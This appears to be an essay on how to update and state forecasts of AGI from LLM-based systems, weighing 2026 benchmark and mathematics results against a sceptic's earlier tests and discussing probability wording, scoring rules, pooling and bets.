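Suppose that if LLM-based systems are a dead end, there is still a 20% chance that developers find a training method that works very well whenever software can check the answer. Dead-end systems pass tests in games, programming and mathematics if developers find this method, and fail all three otherwise. If the systems aren't a dead end, they pass all three either way. The first pass therefore has a likelihood ratio of 100% / 20% = 5 in favor of the systems not being a dead end. After that, the other two passes are certain under either hypothesis, so each has a ratio of 1. The combined ratio is 5, not the 125 that would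 result from treating the three passes as independent.

Real benchmarks have common causes like this. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the main theme of that year's work on the ARC-AGI puzzles was the "refinement loop", in which a system uses feedback to improve its attempt at a task step by step. Four leading laboratories published ARC-AGI scores in 2025, and a laboratory has good reason to train for a test that its rivals also report. Networks with only 7 million parameters and no pretraining also scored competitively on the puzzles, so a good score doesn't require anything like general intelligence.

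Poor results can also share a cause. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) traced much of one model's poor performance to the test setup. The two settings let the model keep its reasoning from one request to the next and condense long conversations. A sceptic who had treated low scores from several models as independent evidence gave them too much weight, because the scores partly reflected the same setup.

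Overlap in the evidence is a good reason to change the probability less, but not to leave it unchanged. A forecaster whose probability stays at 0.1% after a series of results must believe that those results were just as probable if the paradigm is a dead end as if it leads to AGI. That forecaster should have been as ready as any optimist to predict them. Moving from 0.1% to somewhere below 1% is much easier to defend, since it requires only that the total likelihood ratio is below about 10.

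### Bouchard's tests of October 2025

Bouchard's case against near-term AGI is unusually helpful here because it named things that LLMs couldn't do. Bouchard complained that developers choose benchmarks that LLMs can solve and software can grade, and suggested some on which they would do badly. One was to produce a novel scientific discovery or theoretical insight. Another was to play a video game the model had never seen. Bouchard also expected failures on agentic tasks, which a system has to carry out by itself over many steps, for example by operating a computer. (A further suggestion, picking shares that beat the market, could take years to settle because luck can look like skill.)

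These tests had no deadlines or likelihood ratios, and Bouchard was describing the models of 2025. But Bouchard also wrote that performance on agentic tasks was unlikely to improve rapidly, and agreed in the discussion that significant improvement in LLMs' weak areas would be a reason to think AGI was closer. A year later, we can check how much LLMs have improved in those areas.

### A game the model has never seen

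The test closest to Bouchard's is ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize foundation launched in March 2026. It puts a system into a simple turn-based game without instructions, so the system has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. People can solve all the games. ARC Prize's paper on the test reports that the best score for a leading model at launch was 0.50%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for those two models, respectively.

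By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 7.8%. Both scores used ARC Prize's standard harness. A harness is the software around a model that controls, for example, what the model remembers between moves. With a harness that used OpenAI's own memory features, Astra scored 99.9%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that TNW's own launch coverage compared this 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses.

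The scoring makes the rise look steeper. eWeek's *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test* explains that the test squares a system's efficiency, so a system that takes ten times as many steps as a person scores 1%. By this rule,

score = (human steps / AI steps)²,

and a system that finished every level in 14 times as many steps as a person would score only about 0.5%. In practice the early models also failed to finish most levels, so the improvement is real, but a score 125 times as high doesn't mean 125 times the ability. The harness accounts for some of it as well. Nvidia built one with which Claude Opus 5, an earlier model that had scored 30.2%, cleared every level, as TNW also reports.

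Even so, the result contradicted ARC Prize's expectation before the launch that an AI which solved the games would still need many more actions than a person. With OpenAI's memory features, Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Bouchard's definition of AGI requires a system to learn from as few examples as people do. Astra meets that requirement in one narrow setting, though not in its training.

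There are also reasons to keep the likelihood ratio modest. The games are deterministic and have fixed goals, and ARC Prize points out that they lack real-world complexity. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, wrote in February that he expected the new test to last about a year, and that scores would rise fast if laboratories targeted it. Chollet has long doubted that scaling LLMs leads to general intelligence. If he could foresee a result like this, it can't have been extremely improbable on the view that LLMs are a dead end.

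### A new scientific or theoretical result

In the October 2025 discussion, a reader pressed Bouchard on what would count as a novel idea. Bouchard answered that if someone could tell an LLM to read the mathematics literature and come up with new proofs, and it did, that would count.

In July, OpenAI credited GPT-5.6 Sol with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that Astra then solved two of the 68 problems in Epoch AI's benchmark of open questions from the mathematician Paul Erdős, with proofs that software had checked. The attempts cost up to $300 each, and Epoch AI spent over $220,000 more on extra runs that didn't count towards the official score. The success rate was low, but one novel result is enough to refute Bouchard's claim that LLMs had produced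 none. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis announced in November would be a far bigger result if it holds up, although a mathematician worked on it with Claude.

Mathematics suits these systems because software can check their proofs. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested something closer to a scientist's whole job. They gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all of the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar result. Two papers are a small sample, and neither model is the latest. Still, the study is good evidence that a system able to prove a stated theorem can be unable to conduct research that specialists accept.

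The same result can also have different likelihood ratios for different sceptics. Hindustan Times reported that LeCun told an audience in February that LLMs are strong in domains where "language supports reasoning", including mathematics. Proofs by LLMs are therefore not much more surprising on his view than on an optimist's, so he can fairly use a ratio near 1. That ratio isn't justified for Bouchard, who offered the absence of new results as evidence against LLMs.

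### Agentic computer tasks

OpenAI's figures for Astra on agentic tasks are mixed. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that it scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, compared with 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra took about 40 minutes per task and Sol took 75. Astra scored 59.3% on a set of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate a whole workflow. Failing more than half of the workflows would be unacceptable for an office worker, but none of these scores is near zero.

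METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, uses a different scale, the "50% time horizon". This is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the horizon at 214 minutes for GPT-5, which came out two months before Bouchard's post, and at 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. In May, METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

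These numbers are very uncertain. A correction in March cut the values for recent models by up to 20%, and METR considers anything above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. So there is good evidence that the horizon grew quickly up to about 16 hours, but we can't tell from these numbers how far it has grown since. The horizon is also the length of task that a model completes successfully half the time, whereas AGI by Bouchard's definition must be as reliable as a person, and Bouchard's example was a person who gets a task right 99.999% of the time. A system could extend its 50% horizon to a month and still be far less reliable than that.

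### How far these results should move a forecast

In October 2025, a forecaster might have given LLM-based systems a 0.1% chance of reaching AGI, as Bouchard defines it, by 2032. The table gives rough estimates of how probable each result was if these systems will reach AGI by then, and if they won't.

| Result in 2026 | Probability if they will reach AGI by 2032 | Probability if they won't | Likelihood ratio |
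|---|---|---|---|
| More than 60% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness | 80% | 20% | 4 |
| Proofs of open mathematical problems | 90% | 45% | 2 |
| More than 70% on OSWorld 2.0 | 90% | 60% | 1.5 |

If the results were independent, the combined ratio would be 12, and the forecast would rise from 0.1% to 1.2%. But they overlap, since games, proofs and computer tasks all let a system practise and check whether it succeeded. If the ratio is cut to 5 to allow for this, the forecast rises to only 0.5%. With the same ratio, someone who started at 1% would now be at 4.8%.

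A sceptic may object that these estimates come from hindsight, and that laboratories were bound to do well on tests they cared about. If the third column is changed to 40%, 70% and 75% to reflect this objection, the total ratio is about 3 and the forecast is 0.3%, even before allowing for overlap. The 2026 evidence is therefore compatible with a near-zero forecast on a definition as strict as Bouchard's, but it makes an unchanged forecast hard to justify.

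There is a further constraint on the choice of ratios. Before a result comes in, the average of the possible new credences, weighted by their probabilities, has to equal the present one:

P(AGI) = P(AGI | pass) × P(pass) + P(AGI | fail) × P(fail).

If a forecaster at 1% thinks a system is equally likely to pass or fail a test, and failure would lower the forecast to 0.5%, then success has to raise it to 1.5%. Bouchard cited LLMs' low scores on the earlier ARC-AGI-2 puzzles as evidence that they weren't close to human intelligence. Anyone who argued that way has to accept high scores on a harder successor as some evidence in the other direction. By the same rule, an optimist who celebrates a score of 62.7% in September should have been discouraged by a score of 0.5% in March.

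### What sceptics have said since September

After Astra's results, Chollet brought his forecast for AGI forward and said that progress was twice as fast as he had predicted, according to Pixel Magazine. He had claimed in the abstract of his 2025 talk, *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, that large-scale pretraining "has plateaued on true generalization". The two statements are compatible, because Astra's results also depend on what developers do after pretraining. He and his colleagues don't think AGI has arrived, however. ARC Prize called Astra a "step-function change" but added that "we are not claiming that it is AGI", and its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that the evidence for calling it AGI is still lacking.

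Marcus has not changed his view much. On 6 September he replied to Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, who had declared that Astra was AGI. According to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* (2026), Marcus said that Huang had offered neither a definition nor enough evidence, and that Astra might meet one or two of the ten criteria for AGI that Marcus had drawn up with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. Marcus also asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to call Astra AGI (Fortune, 2026). Huang does have one, because Nvidia sold the chips on which OpenAI trained Astra, so his opinion should be discounted, but this doesn't affect the test results.

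LeCun's examples still come from the physical world. His reply to Musk in November was about self-driving cars, and in the interview that 杨 reported later that month, he said getting systems to understand the real world is "really hard". Neither ARC-AGI-3 nor a mathematical proof is direct evidence of whether a robot can do what a cat can.

LeCun's claim in February that LLMs can't predict the consequences of actions has become harder to defend. According to ARC Prize, Astra built compact symbolic models of how unfamiliar games worked and used them to plan its moves. In a separate run in which it could write code, it built a program for finding its way through a maze, added rules for guards and moving patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened. LeCun can answer that these games are discrete, and that he had already said generative methods fail on continuous, noisy data. That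 answer is fair, but it leaves him with a narrower claim than his original one about LLMs in general.

Others doubt the scores themselves. OpenAI changed five published figures after the launch, TNW reports, and two Stanford researchers complained that OpenAI's documentation gave hardly any detail about one of its tests for false statements. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* cites independent researchers who attribute Astra's records to heavy prompt optimisation. These objections apply most to OpenAI's own numbers and less to the 62.7%, which ARC Prize measured itself using the same harness for every company.

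### Refinements and retreats

Sceptics who say that Astra isn't AGI are sometimes repeating a standard they have always held, though they are often accused of moving the goalposts. ARC Prize said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove a system was AGI, and it said the same in September. It also reported that its own expectation about action efficiency had failed, which people protecting a theory tend to leave out.

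A later refinement can be fair too, if it comes with a new prediction that could fail and an honest change to the old probability. Suppose Bouchard now said a real test would use commercial video games, which are longer and messier than ARC Prize's. That would be reasonable, because the original example was a newly released game. But it would be a retreat if Bouchard used it to keep the forecast at exactly 0.1%, or changed the requirement again once a model had mastered a commercial game.

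Marcus argues in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that performance on individual tasks, however impressive, is not sufficient evidence of general intelligence. This is true of any single task, but taken alone it could be used to dismiss every future result. Marcus's ten criteria prevent that because they commit him to a test. If Astra meets one or two of them and a later model meets eight, he will have to change his mind or explain why his list was wrong.

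Optimists also change their positions, usually by adopting a weaker definition of AGI. In the spring, according to R&D World, Huang said that AGI existed, by which he meant an agent that could create a briefly viral app worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at 0%. In September he announced that Astra had achieved AGI, which seems inconsistent with his earlier claim that it already existed. Brockman was more careful at Astra's launch. He said that people might look back in a couple of years and decide that AGI was created "about this time", perhaps with this model, a claim that is almost impossible to refute before 2028.

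Forrester defined AGI before announcing its arrival in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, so it can't be accused of weakening the definition afterward. But the first of its four stages, "competent AGI", only has to work within a specific domain under close supervision. One forecaster could give 99% to competent AGI and another 0.1% to Bouchard's AGI without disagreeing.

### Evidence that should lower the estimate

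The list of observations also needs some with likelihood ratios below 1, because a procedure that can only raise the probability is no better than one that can't change it. The most informative would be a stall in progress despite growing investment. Suppose spending on LLM-based systems doubles over the next two years, while their performance on long tasks and unfamiliar problems hardly improves. A forecaster might give this a 10% chance if the systems will reach AGI by 2040 and a 40% chance if they won't. The likelihood ratio is then ¼, which would lower a 25% forecast of AGI by 2040 to about 8%.

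If progress stalls, the forecaster has to check why. According to Live Science, OpenAI has dropped its planned release of a successor model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns. If laboratories keep their best models private or pause training, public scores may stop rising for reasons that have little to do with the paradigm's limits. A long pause should still lower the probability of AGI by a near date, but it would be almost no evidence about whether LLM-based systems could eventually reach AGI.

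Astra also supplied some evidence on this side. Alongside its gains, TNW reports that Astra scored 61 on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, the same as the model it replaced, and did worse than that model on banking support and reasoning over long documents. A single flat score warrants a ratio only slightly below 1, especially as the firm rebuilt the index with harder tasks the next day. Several consecutive releases that improved on games and mathematics but not on ordinary office work would deserve much more weight, because they would suggest that the gains come from training for particular tests.

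Missed deadlines should also lower an optimist's estimate. In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities that match or exceed those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* turns this into a more precise, checkable prediction and gives reasons to doubt it. Suppose an optimist is 70% sure that LLM-based systems will reach this level by 2040, and gives a 50% chance that, if they do, it will happen by early 2027. A missed deadline is then half as likely if the systems will get there by 2040 as if they won't (a likelihood ratio of 50% / 100% = ½), so the 70% should fall to about 54%. An optimist who moves the date to 2029 and stays at 70% is ignoring evidence as much as a sceptic who stays at 0.1%.

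## Stating the forecast and scoring it

A forecaster can express the same credence as "LLMs are a dead end", "AGI from LLMs is very unlikely" or "0.4%", and readers will act on each differently. The wording also determines whether anyone can score the forecast later.

### Words for low probabilities

In March 1951, American intelligence officials reported that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, in *Words of Estimative Probability*, recalls that a State Department official asked him what odds the phrase meant. Kent had meant about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, much higher odds than the official had assumed. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the sentence with him, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

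Readers also disagree about what sceptics' words mean. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) combines several studies and puts the average reading of "unlikely" at about 20% and of "very unlikely" at about 12%. If respondents to the AAAI survey used the words this way, the 76% who chose one or the other put the chance of AGI from scaling between 12% and 20% on average.

Individual readings vary widely around these averages. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, showed 924 volunteers sentences from American intelligence reports and asked what probabilities the writers had meant. For "very unlikely", the volunteers' best estimates had a standard deviation of 21 percentage points, although the official range, 5% to 20%, is only 15 points wide. They also took "almost no chance" to mean a higher probability than it does in the official guidelines. Readers generally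 overestimate low probabilities, according to the European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*.

Professional forecasters have the same trouble. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, 10 of 19 avalanche forecasters took "likely" to mean 50% or less, and one took it to mean 8%. Speakers may not notice the problem because, as the review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* explains, many studies find that people use such words consistently themselves but differ widely from one another. (Other studies dispute the consistency.)

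Using "possible" instead is worse, because some people read it as near zero and others as near 50%. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) also found that most of the 19 language models tested assign "unlikely" a higher probability than people do. A chatbot that converts a sceptic's "unlikely" into a number may therefore give a higher probability than the sceptic meant.

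Official scales of probability terms are too coarse to be much help near zero. They usually have five to nine steps, according to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's lowest term, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything under 1%, so it can't distinguish 0.9% from one in a million. Kent's lowest band above "impossibility" is "almost certainly not", which runs from about 2% to 12%. Neither scale includes "dead end", and some people who use that term may only mean that LLMs need another idea.

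The simplest remedy is to put the number beside the words, as in "very unlikely (0.4%)". In the experiment by Wintle and colleagues, volunteers who saw only the words gave ranges that overlapped the official ones by an average of 32%. Adding numbers in brackets raised the average overlap to 66%. A link to a table of definitions raised it only to 39%, partly because fewer than half of the volunteers opened the table.

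### Comparisons with other events

Bouchard later acknowledged that a comparison like the one with Jill Stein winning the presidency works only if the audience and the speaker agree on how likely the comparison event is. One reader may give Stein a one in a thousand chance and another may give her a one in a billion chance, and each will think that Bouchard agrees with them.

Coin tosses are a better comparison for small probabilities because everyone can work out the odds. The chance of seven heads in a row is about 0.8%, ten is just under 0.1%, and twenty is about one in a million. A forecaster can also test their own belief privately by choosing between two hypothetical free tickets that would pay $10,000 on the same day in 2040. One pays if ten tosses all land heads, and the other pays if referees have confirmed AGI from an LLM-based system. Someone who prefers the AGI ticket thinks that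 outcome has a probability above about 0.1%, even if they have publicly given a lower number.

### Confidence in a probability

Bouchard gave "upwards of 95%" as the confidence in the 0.1% limit for AGI by 2032. Suppose the other 5% stands for cases in which the right figure would have been 10%. Then

95% × 0.1% + 5% × 10% = 0.095% + 0.5% ≈ 0.6%.

On this reading, Bouchard's probability of AGI by 2032 is 0.6%, six times the stated limit. It would be about 0.15% if the right figure in those cases were 1%, and about 2.6% if it were 50%.

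Bouchard may instead have meant that the 0.1% already allows for being wrong. The 95% then doesn't change the probability, but readers can still use it to judge how easily the forecast would move. Suppose one forecaster reaches 0.6% by the calculation above, and another reaches it from a record of thousands of similar cases in which the event happened 0.6% of the time. News then arrives that is ten times as likely if the right figure is 10% as it is if the right figure is 0.1%. The first forecaster's credence in the 10% figure rises from 5% to about 34%, which raises the forecast to about 3.5%, while the forecast based on the long record hardly changes.

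A statement of confidence is useful if the forecaster also explains what would change the forecast, but it can't replace the probability. *Looking at the Fine Print*, a commentary on American intelligence estimates, similarly argues that confidence makes sense only when attached to an estimate of likelihood.

### Giving a range or no number

Bouchard dislikes making up numbers for events like these because people take them too literally. He thinks a number can be fine for conveying an impression, as when someone rates a first date 7 out of 10. Kent had a similar rule for intelligence reports. If the evidence didn't justify any odds, he wanted the writer to say only that the event was "possible", with no modifier, so that readers would know to plan for it.

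Sarma and colleagues recommend using AGI forecasts to choose scenarios for planning rather than optimising around a single estimate. Defence planners similarly prepare for an attack without first agreeing on how likely it is.

Many philosophers defend a more formal version of this caution, called imprecise probability. When the evidence is too thin to support a single probability, they represent a person's belief as a set of probabilities, such as everything from 0.01% to 5%. The forecaster updates each member of the set by Bayes's rule, so an observation with a likelihood ratio of 10 changes this range to 0.1% to about 34%. Unlike a single number, a range can show whether a forecast of 1% is well studied or a guess.

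A very wide range can prevent a forecaster from learning from evidence, though. Someone who claims complete ignorance, and so gives every probability between 0 and 1, will have the same range after any amount of ordinary evidence, because as each probability in the set moves, another takes its place.

A range may also leave a decision open. The hypothetical $500 million government programme from the beginning broke even at a probability of 0.5%. With a range of 0.01% to 5%, it is worth anything from $10 million to $5 billion. The official could choose the option whose worst expected result across the range is least bad, which means funding the programme, or spend only if every probability in the range favours spending, which means declining. The first rule leads to the same choice as a credence of 5%, so an official who follows it is in effect relying on a single number that nobody has defended.

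If the range were 0.01% to 0.3%, all of it would fall below the break-even point, and the official could decline without choosing a number within it. So ranges are worth reporting, but alongside a best estimate.

Scenario planning also requires judgements of probability. Sarma and colleagues want planners to pick plausible scenarios, and judging a scenario plausible is a rough judgement of its probability. They concede that money spent on speculative scenarios can't be spent on other things, and that pointing to catastrophic risks can justify almost any amount of spending. A planner needs some idea of how probable a scenario is to know when to stop spending on it.

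### Two scoring rules

A scoring rule grades a probability once the outcome is known. The Brier score is the square of the difference between the forecast p and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

Brier score = (p − outcome)².

The logarithmic score uses only the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

logarithmic score = −ln(probability given to the actual outcome).

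Lower scores are better under both rules, and forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they really believe. The table shows the scores for five forecasts of AGI by a given date.

| Forecast | Brier score if no AGI | Brier score if AGI | Logarithmic score if no AGI | Logarithmic score if AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.105 | 2.3 |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.980 | 0.010 | 4.6 |
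| 0.1% | 0.000001 | 0.998 | 0.001 | 6.9 |
| One in a million | almost 0 | almost 1 | 0.000001 | 13.8 |
| Zero | 0 | 1 | 0 | infinite |

The Brier score is almost the same for a forecast of 0.1% as for one of 1%, even if AGI arrives. Suppose two people each forecast 1,000 events, of which ten happen. One gives every event a 1% chance and the other 0.1%. Their total Brier scores are 9.90 and 9.98, so being wrong by a factor of ten raises the total by less than 1%. The same error raises the total logarithmic score by 25%, from 56 to 70.

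Anyone who wants to know whether a sceptic's 0.1% should have been 1% needs the logarithmic score. It gives an infinite penalty to a forecast of zero if the event happens, and no later success can make up for that. This is harsh but reasonable, since someone who forecasts zero has claimed that no evidence could ever change their mind. A tournament can avoid infinite scores by refusing forecasts below, say, 0.1%, but then sceptics can't enter a lower number even if they have a good argument for it.

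The drawback of the logarithmic score is that one surprise can outweigh hundreds of good forecasts. If a judge wrongly rules that an event happened, a forecaster who gave it a one-in-a-million chance loses 13.8 points. Forecasters who give probabilities that low should allow for mistakes by the judge as well as mistakes in their own argument.

### Testing the view before 2040

Neither rule can show much about a forecaster from a single forecast. If AGI hasn't arrived by 2040, a forecaster who gave it a 0.1% chance will beat one who gave it 1% by only 0.009 points. People also need to decide before 2040 which forecaster to believe.

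A better test is a set of forecasts with nearer dates that follow from the same view of the paradigm. Someone who thinks LLMs can't learn efficiently or work reliably should expect them not to reach certain milestones soon. The table gives an example with invented probabilities. A real version would also need someone to judge the forecasts and an exact test for each one.

| Event by the end of 2027 | Sceptic | Optimist |
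|---|---|---|
| An LLM-based system learns a newly released commercial video game in as few hours of play as a typical person | 5% | 50% |
| One completes 99% of a fixed set of day-long office tasks without help | 3% | 30% |
| Researchers accept a system's answers to at least half of 20 unpublished research questions | 10% | 50% |
| A system keeps training on the job for six months and improves without losing older skills | 5% | 40% |

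If none of these events happens, the sceptic's total logarithmic score is 0.24 and the optimist's is 2.25, a clear win for the sceptic, since lower scores are better. If only the video-game event happens, the sceptic scores 3.18 and the optimist still scores 2.25. Any one of the four events would put the optimist ahead.

Four questions are too few to show calibration, and their results may share a cause, as benchmark results often do. By the rule of three, about 60 independent questions would be enough to support a forecaster's 5% estimate if none of the events happened, but no practical number of questions could support an estimate of 0.1%.

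Sarma and colleagues also warn that someone who is well calibrated on short, precise questions may be badly calibrated on AGI. That is a good reason to choose questions that test the forecaster's argument. A sceptic who correctly predicts next year's chip sales has shown skill but provides little evidence about whether LLMs can learn from a few examples. Sceptics who won't make a short-term forecast from their view should explain why it supports such a confident long-term one.

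### Pooling forecasts

Someone who has to use several people's forecasts can get very different answers from different ways of combining them. Suppose three forecasters give 0.01%, 1% and 30%. Their ordinary average is

(0.01% + 1% + 30%) / 3 ≈ 10%.

Another method is to convert each forecast to odds, multiply the three odds together and take the cube root. This is the geometric mean of the odds:

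(0.0001 × 0.0101 × 0.4286)^(1/3) ≈ 0.0076, which is a probability of about 0.75%.

The ordinary average depends almost entirely on the 30% forecast. If the lowest forecaster changes 0.01% to one in a million, the average is still about 10%, but the geometric mean falls to 0.16%. If that forecaster says zero, the geometric mean is zero, or undefined if another forecaster says 100%. If one forecaster says 100% and nobody says zero, the geometric mean is 100%, and the ordinary average of the three forecasts is at least 33%.

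The geometric mean treats the gap between 0.01% and 1% as about as important as the gap between 1% and 50%. That makes sense only if the low forecasters can tell 0.01% from 1%, and the experiments on overconfidence suggest that few people can. An ordinary average also better reflects the chance that an argument is wrong. If the three forecasters disagree mainly about whether one argument is sound, a reader who isn't sure who is right should weight each forecast by the chance that it is right. Weights of 60%, 30% and 10%, from the lowest forecast to the highest, give 3.3%. For this question, a weighted average seems safer than the geometric mean, as long as nobody in the pool carelessly forecasts 100%.

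Pooling forecasts works best if people write down their own estimates before they see anyone else's. In a later post, Bouchard said that the honest figure for AGI by 2032 might be below 1 in 10,000, and that the only reason to give a higher one was a wish to stay near other people's predictions. Bouchard called adjusting a forecast for that reason a bad practice, and it is one for anyone whose forecast will be pooled. If forecasters have already moved towards one another, the pool counts the same opinions more than once. A forecaster can still treat informed disagreement as evidence, but should report their estimates from both before and after taking it into account.

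### Bets

A bet makes it costly to exaggerate. During the October 2025 discussion, a reader told Bouchard that he would "bet a lot of money" on LLMs doing new mathematics within two years, by combining results from the whole literature to solve open problems. The prediction suited a bet because it was near-term and central to the disagreement, but it wasn't yet a bet because the reader named no stake, odds or judge.

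Bets are a poor test of confidence in forecasts about distant, improbable events. Someone who gives AGI by the end of 2032 a 0.1% chance should in theory be willing to risk $999 to win $1. But if both sides hand over their stakes now, the sceptic gives up roughly $265 in interest over about six years, at 4% a year. The sceptic could therefore decline the bet and still sincerely hold the 0.1% forecast.

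The optimist could instead pay the sceptic $10 now, and the sceptic could promise to pay $1,000 if AGI arrives in time. A sceptic who puts the probability of that at 0.1% expects to gain $9, and an optimist who puts it at 10% expects to gain $90. This avoids the lost interest, but the optimist has to trust the sceptic to pay years later, when $1,000 may matter much less to both of them. Some people would also make the bet for fun or publicity, whatever they believe. Larger bets on questions that a judge can settle within a year or two, such as those in the table above, would reveal more about what each side believes.

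### Two model statements

A complete forecast states the event, the date, who will judge the outcome, and a single probability, and it shows how the forecaster reached that probability. The first example is from a forecaster who doubts that LLMs will reach AGI but doesn't put the probability near zero. The arithmetic uses the argument-error formula: 80% × 1% + 20% × 20% ≈ 5%.

> The probability is 5% that three referees named in advance will confirm by 31 December 2040 that an AI system can do 90% of the jobs on the attached list as well as a typical professional, and that a neural network trained first to predict text does most of that system's reasoning and planning. The main reason for doubt is that such systems learn little on the job and leave too many errors uncaught in long projects. This argument has a 20% chance of being flawed. If it is flawed, the probability is about 20%; if it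 is sound, about 1%. If a system completes 99% of the attached month-long projects by the end of 2028, the forecast will rise to about 20%. If spending doubles by then and success on those projects hardly improves, the forecast will fall to about 1%. Otherwise it will fall to about 3%.

If the forecaster gives the first outcome a 15% chance and the second 30%, the weighted average of the three revised figures is about 5%, as it should be.

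The second forecaster defends a near-zero probability, which is much easier when the definition of AGI is demanding and the date is close. Here the formula gives 95% × 0.05% + 5% × 5% ≈ 0.3%.

> There is a 0.3% probability that three referees named in advance will confirm by 31 December 2032 that an LLM-based system does every task on the attached list of intellectual work as well and as reliably as people, and needs no more examples than people do to learn something new. The probability is this low mainly because LLMs learn far less efficiently than people when a task resembles nothing in their training data, and no method now in use seems likely to close that gap in time. There is a 5% chance that this argument is flawed. If it is, the probability is still only about 5%, because the system would also have to become as reliable as a person within about six years. If the argument is sound,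 the probability is about 0.05%. The 0.3% combines the two cases, and reasonable estimates from the same evidence run from 0.05% to 2%. There is a 4% chance that by the end of 2028 a system will learn ten newly released commercial video games in as few hours of play as a typical person. If that happens, the forecast will rise to about 3%, and otherwise it will fall to about 0.2%.
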